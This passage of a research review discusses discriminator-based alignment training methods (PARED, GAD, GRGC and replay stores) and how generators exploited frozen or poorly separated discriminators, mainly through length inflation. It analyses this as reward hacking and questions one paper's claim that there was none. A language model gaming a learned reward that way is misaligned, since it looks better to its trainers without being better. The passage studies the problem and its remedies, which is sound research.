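Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built such a discriminator for a method called PARED. The reference texts were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. The generator was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each audience had its own discriminator, which never read the text itself and received only eight numbers:

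- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from another language model
- the shares of five topics, which an algorithm had derived from the vocabulary of the answers
- the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048

The discriminator multiplies these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products by 44 learned coefficients, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability D that the answer is a reference answer. The reward is log D. Researchers can read the coefficients to see what the discriminator rewards, but it can penalise only what the eight features capture. None of them measures repetition, so repetition lowers the reward only if it changes the helpfulness score or another feature.

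Wiliński and colleagues tracked training with AUC, the probability that the discriminator scores a randomly chosen reference answer above a randomly chosen generated one. An AUC of 1 means the discriminator always ranks the reference answer higher, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. Below 0.5, it tends to score the generator's answers higher.

The main comparison started from a generator already trained by likelihood on the reference answers. The researchers fitted the discriminator once and froze it in one run, and kept refitting it on the generator's recent answers in the other. The last row of the table gives an estimate of the average number of tokens each generated answer would have to gain or lose for the lengths to match those of the reference answers.

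| Measure | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, first 50 steps | 574 | 553 |
| Average length, last 50 steps | 1,480 | 648 |
| AUC near the end of training | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Mismatch in length, in tokens | about 950 to 990 | about 130 to 175 |

The reference answers averaged 532 tokens. At the end of the frozen run, the discriminator scored a generated answer above a reference answer about 92% of the time, although the generated answers were almost three times as long as they should have been. Refitting prevented most of the excess length, but answers in the refitted run still grew by 17% and ended 22% longer than the reference answers.

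### What the length coefficients did

In the frozen discriminator for adults, the coefficient on length was 2.57 and the one on squared length was 2.75. For children they were 3.75 and 0.88. The lengths in the formula are fractions of 2,048 tokens, so growth from 574 to 1,480 tokens is a change from 0.28 to 0.72. For adults this adds

$$2.57\,(0.72-0.28)+2.75\,(0.72^2-0.28^2)\approx 2.4$$

to the log-odds that the answer is a reference answer. An answer that started with D = 0.5 would end with D = 0.91, which raises its reward from −0.69 to −0.09. For children the same growth adds about 2.1.

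Length is also multiplied by the other features, so these figures are not the full effect of length. For both audiences, the coefficient is negative for length times helpfulness and positive for length times harmlessness. For an answer with a helpfulness score of 8 out of 10 and a harmlessness score of 9, these two products raise the gain to about 2.8 for adults and 2.2 for children. The products of length and topic would change the gain further.

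Surprisingly, the discriminator rewarded length even though the generator's answers were not shorter than the reference answers when training began. After likelihood training, the two sets of answers were hard to distinguish, and the refitted run began with an AUC of only 0.522. The coefficients in the frozen run may therefore have reflected small, partly accidental differences between the sets. Such differences would matter little in a classifier used only to tell the sets apart, but GRPO amplified them for 1,250 steps.

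A second pair of runs is consistent with this explanation. When the generator started from the original chat model, without likelihood training, the discriminator had much more to learn from, with an initial AUC of 0.83. Freezing it did not make the answers much longer, and the mismatch in length was about the same in both runs. The explanation remains a guess, because there was only one pair of runs per starting point, but the second pair does show that freezing a discriminator doesn't always lead to runaway length.

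### Training without the length feature

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the quality of each trained model's answers against the original chat model's on 800 test items, comparing every pair in both orders. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won, excluding ties.

| Discriminator's features | Starting point | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, including length | Original chat model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
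| Eight, including length | After likelihood training | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | Original chat model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | After likelihood training | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The model trained on likelihood alone had a win rate of 79.0%, so training against the frozen eight-feature discriminator made it considerably worse. Training against a refitted discriminator improved the model, and its answers beat those of the frozen run in 84.2% of direct comparisons. Without the length feature, freezing the discriminator did almost no harm, so most of the harm came through length. Developers who can identify such a shortcut in advance may be able to remove it and skip the refitting.

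The length feature also lowered the win rate. Starting from the original chat model, the refitted discriminator won 72.1% with length and 84.6% without it. Wiliński and colleagues judged the two sets of features in separate batches and advise comparing only within a set, but a baseline trained on 500 reference answers scored almost the same in both batches, 57.9% and 58.0%. The 12-point gap is therefore unlikely to come from the judging alone. Refitting limits how far the generator can exploit a feature but doesn't make the feature useful.

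An AUC near 0.5 also does not show that the two collections match. This kind of discriminator does no better than guessing once the averages of the features, their squares and their products are the same in both collections, even if the collections differ in other ways. In the refitted run that followed likelihood training, a broader measure of the distance between the two sets of features roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the AUC stayed near 0.5. According to the judge, the generator's answers improved while moving away from the reference answers. The judge may favour longer answers, as Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge, and the reference answers came from a language model rather than people.

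The results were weaker with a second generator, Google's Gemma 3-4B. Training against the refitted discriminator raised Gemma's win rate from 50.1% after likelihood training to 61.8%, but rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly, with no discriminator, raised it to 75.9%.

Refitting may not be enough when the discriminator reads the whole text. Wiliński and colleagues describe VARL, a related method from *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) that combines a correctness check with a discriminator updated throughout training. By their account, discriminators that read complete stories exploited length and made training unstable, while those that read summarised features were more stable. A discriminator limited to a few chosen features has fewer shortcuts to exploit, but it misses faults that those features don't cover.

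### Longer answers despite refitting

Chi and colleagues reported that training with the refitted discriminator showed "no sign of reward hacking". The answer lengths in their results suggest a weaker conclusion. The table shows the score GPT-4o gave each model on the chat prompts, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 and averaged 329 tokens.

| Generator | Before training | Likelihood training | GAD |
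|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 (339) | 47.5 (318) | 48.9 (438) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 (345) | 49.2 (320) | 50.8 (414) |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 (322) | 50.6 (319) | 52.1 (439) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 (334) | 47.6 (329) | 48.1 (372) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 (329) | 49.7 (320) | 50.3 (395) |

GAD's answers were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's for every generator. On these prompts they were also longer than the starting model's, although Chi and colleagues say that GAD preserves the starting model's lengths, which fits some of their other test sets. The published figures may understate the growth, because the researchers chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length. They also told GPT-4o to consider an answer's level of detail, so some of GAD's advantage could come from length.

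This growth is small compared with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, and refitting clearly prevented the worst outcome. But Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, call it "strong length inflation". For GAD, they report 438 tokens with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator and 396 with the 1.5-billion-parameter one, compared with the teacher's 329. Their figures for the larger model match the earlier ones to a tenth of a token, so they are probably the same measurement. The result for the smaller model, whose answers were 20% longer than the teacher's, is new evidence.

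Cui and colleagues trace GAD's problems to a mismatch between the discriminator's training and its use. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the generator's, while GRPO only compares the generator's answers with each other. For a given average score, the discriminator's loss is always lowest when all the generator's answers score the same. If the teacher's answer scores 2, for example, the average loss is 0.127 when two generated answers both score 0, and 0.181 when one scores −1 and the other 1.

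GRPO's rescaling then magnifies tiny differences. Two answers that score 0.00 and 0.02 get the same advantages as two that score 0 and 2, so a difference caused by noise or a slight preference for length can affect the update as much as a real difference in quality. The researchers measured how often this could happen over 192,000 groups of eight answers. In about 8.5% of GAD's groups, the spread of scores was less than 15% of the spread across all answers at that training step, and this share hardly changed during training.

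The proposed remedy, GRGC, adds a term to the discriminator's loss that pulls each group's eight sorted scores towards the spacing of a bell curve centred on the group's average. Before GRPO uses the scores, GRGC also standardises them and raises their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping the signs, so a standardised score of 2 becomes 2.83 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.35. This widens the gaps between clearly better and clearly worse answers.

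With GRGC, the two generators wrote 328 and 336 tokens on average, close to the teacher's 329. Scores from a Qwen judge rose from 48.4 to 50.2 for the larger generator and from 46.1 to 47.4 for the smaller one, so GAD's extra length was not necessary for quality. It's unclear whether poorly separated scores had caused the extra length, because GRGC changes the rewards in several ways and the researchers didn't test length separately. A test on 500 mathematics problems, which didn't use a language model as judge, gives some independent support for the gain in quality. The smaller generator solved 46.4% of them before training, 44.0% after GAD and 49.6% after GRGC.

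### Eight identical answers

Between 1.3% and 1.9% of the 64,000 GRGC groups in each third of training, or roughly 800 to 1,200, also had very little spread in their scores. In each of these groups, the generator had written the same answer eight times. GRPO learns nothing from such a group because all its rewards are equal.

Identical answers to a prompt could be a sign of collapse within that prompt, but they could also be harmless. Some prompts have one short correct answer, and a good model sampled eight times should repeat it. The share rose from 1.28% in the first third of training to 1.90% in the second and 1.86% in the last, which would fit a slight loss of variety. But Cui and colleagues didn't report the share for the model before training, so there is no baseline. The count also covers only GRGC's run, not GAD's, and excludes answers that differ by a word or two.

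### Replaying older answers

In the earlier two-template example, refitting let the generator return to an abandoned template once that template's score had recovered. Ma and colleagues describe a version of this problem for chat models, in which a prompt has a correct answer A, an invented answer B and an unhelpful refusal C. If training moves the generator from B to C, the discriminator's new examples contain almost no B, though the generator can still write it.

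An invented example shows how B becomes attractive again. Suppose the teacher gives A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. The generator used to give A 20%, B 70% and C 10% of the time, and now gives A 20%, B 1% and C 79%. The best possible score for each output is the log of the ratio of the teacher's share to the share in the discriminator's examples.

| Answer | Latest answers only | Half latest, half older |
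|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| B, invented | 1.61 | −1.96 |
| C, refusal | −2.76 | −2.19 |

A discriminator that trains only on the latest answers scores the invented answer highest, which rewards the generator for going back to it. If half of its training examples come from the earlier period, the discriminator scores the correct answer highest and both failures low.

Ma and colleagues do this with a store of 4,096 recent comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the teacher's answer and an answer by the generator. Half of every discriminator batch comes from the store. The generator still trains only on fresh answers, so the older ones affect the generator only through the discriminator's score.

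Training on older answers also makes the discriminator's score less sensitive to sudden changes in the generator. In the researchers' two-mode example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the generator gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. A discriminator trained on only the generator's latest answers scores A 2.77 higher than B. If half of the generator's examples are instead stored answers, split evenly between A and B, the mix is 35% A and 65% B, and the difference falls to 2.01. A still scores clearly higher, but the generator gets a weaker push towards it.

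Mixing in older answers can also bias the score. If the generator in the example then matched the teacher exactly while the store remained evenly divided, A would still score 0.77 higher than B, and training would push the generator past the target until the older answers left the store. Ma and colleagues prove that mixing in older answers makes the score more accurate only if it reduces noise by more than the bias it adds. Their store covers only about 16 of roughly 750 adversarial training steps, so it would no longer contain a failure that the generator abandoned earlier than that. PARED's refitting goes further back because half the weight in each fit stays on the answers from the start of training.

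The measured gains are modest. Compared with GAD given the same amount of discriminator training, the method raised average scores by 1.1 to 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 1.0 to 2.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, depending on which of three language models served as judge. The method scored higher in all 24 combinations of generator, judge and test set, though the researchers note that these results are not independent because they share prompts and reference answers. GAD improved on likelihood training by only 0.5 points for the Qwen model under the first judge, so a gain of this size matters within this line of work.

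There is only indirect evidence that storing older answers keeps the generator from returning to failures it had abandoned. Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the generator's latest one. This rate fell below 50% at six of the 748 updates with GAD, and at one with the store of older answers. Its standard deviation over time was 0.087 with GAD and 0.068 with the store. These figures come from a single run in which the generator was changing too, so they don't isolate the discriminator's behaviour. They also don't show what kinds of answers the generator was writing, so they can't establish whether old failures returned. On average, GAD's discriminator still scored the teacher's answer higher 89% of the time, so a discriminator that read the full text could easily distinguish the generator from GPT-5.
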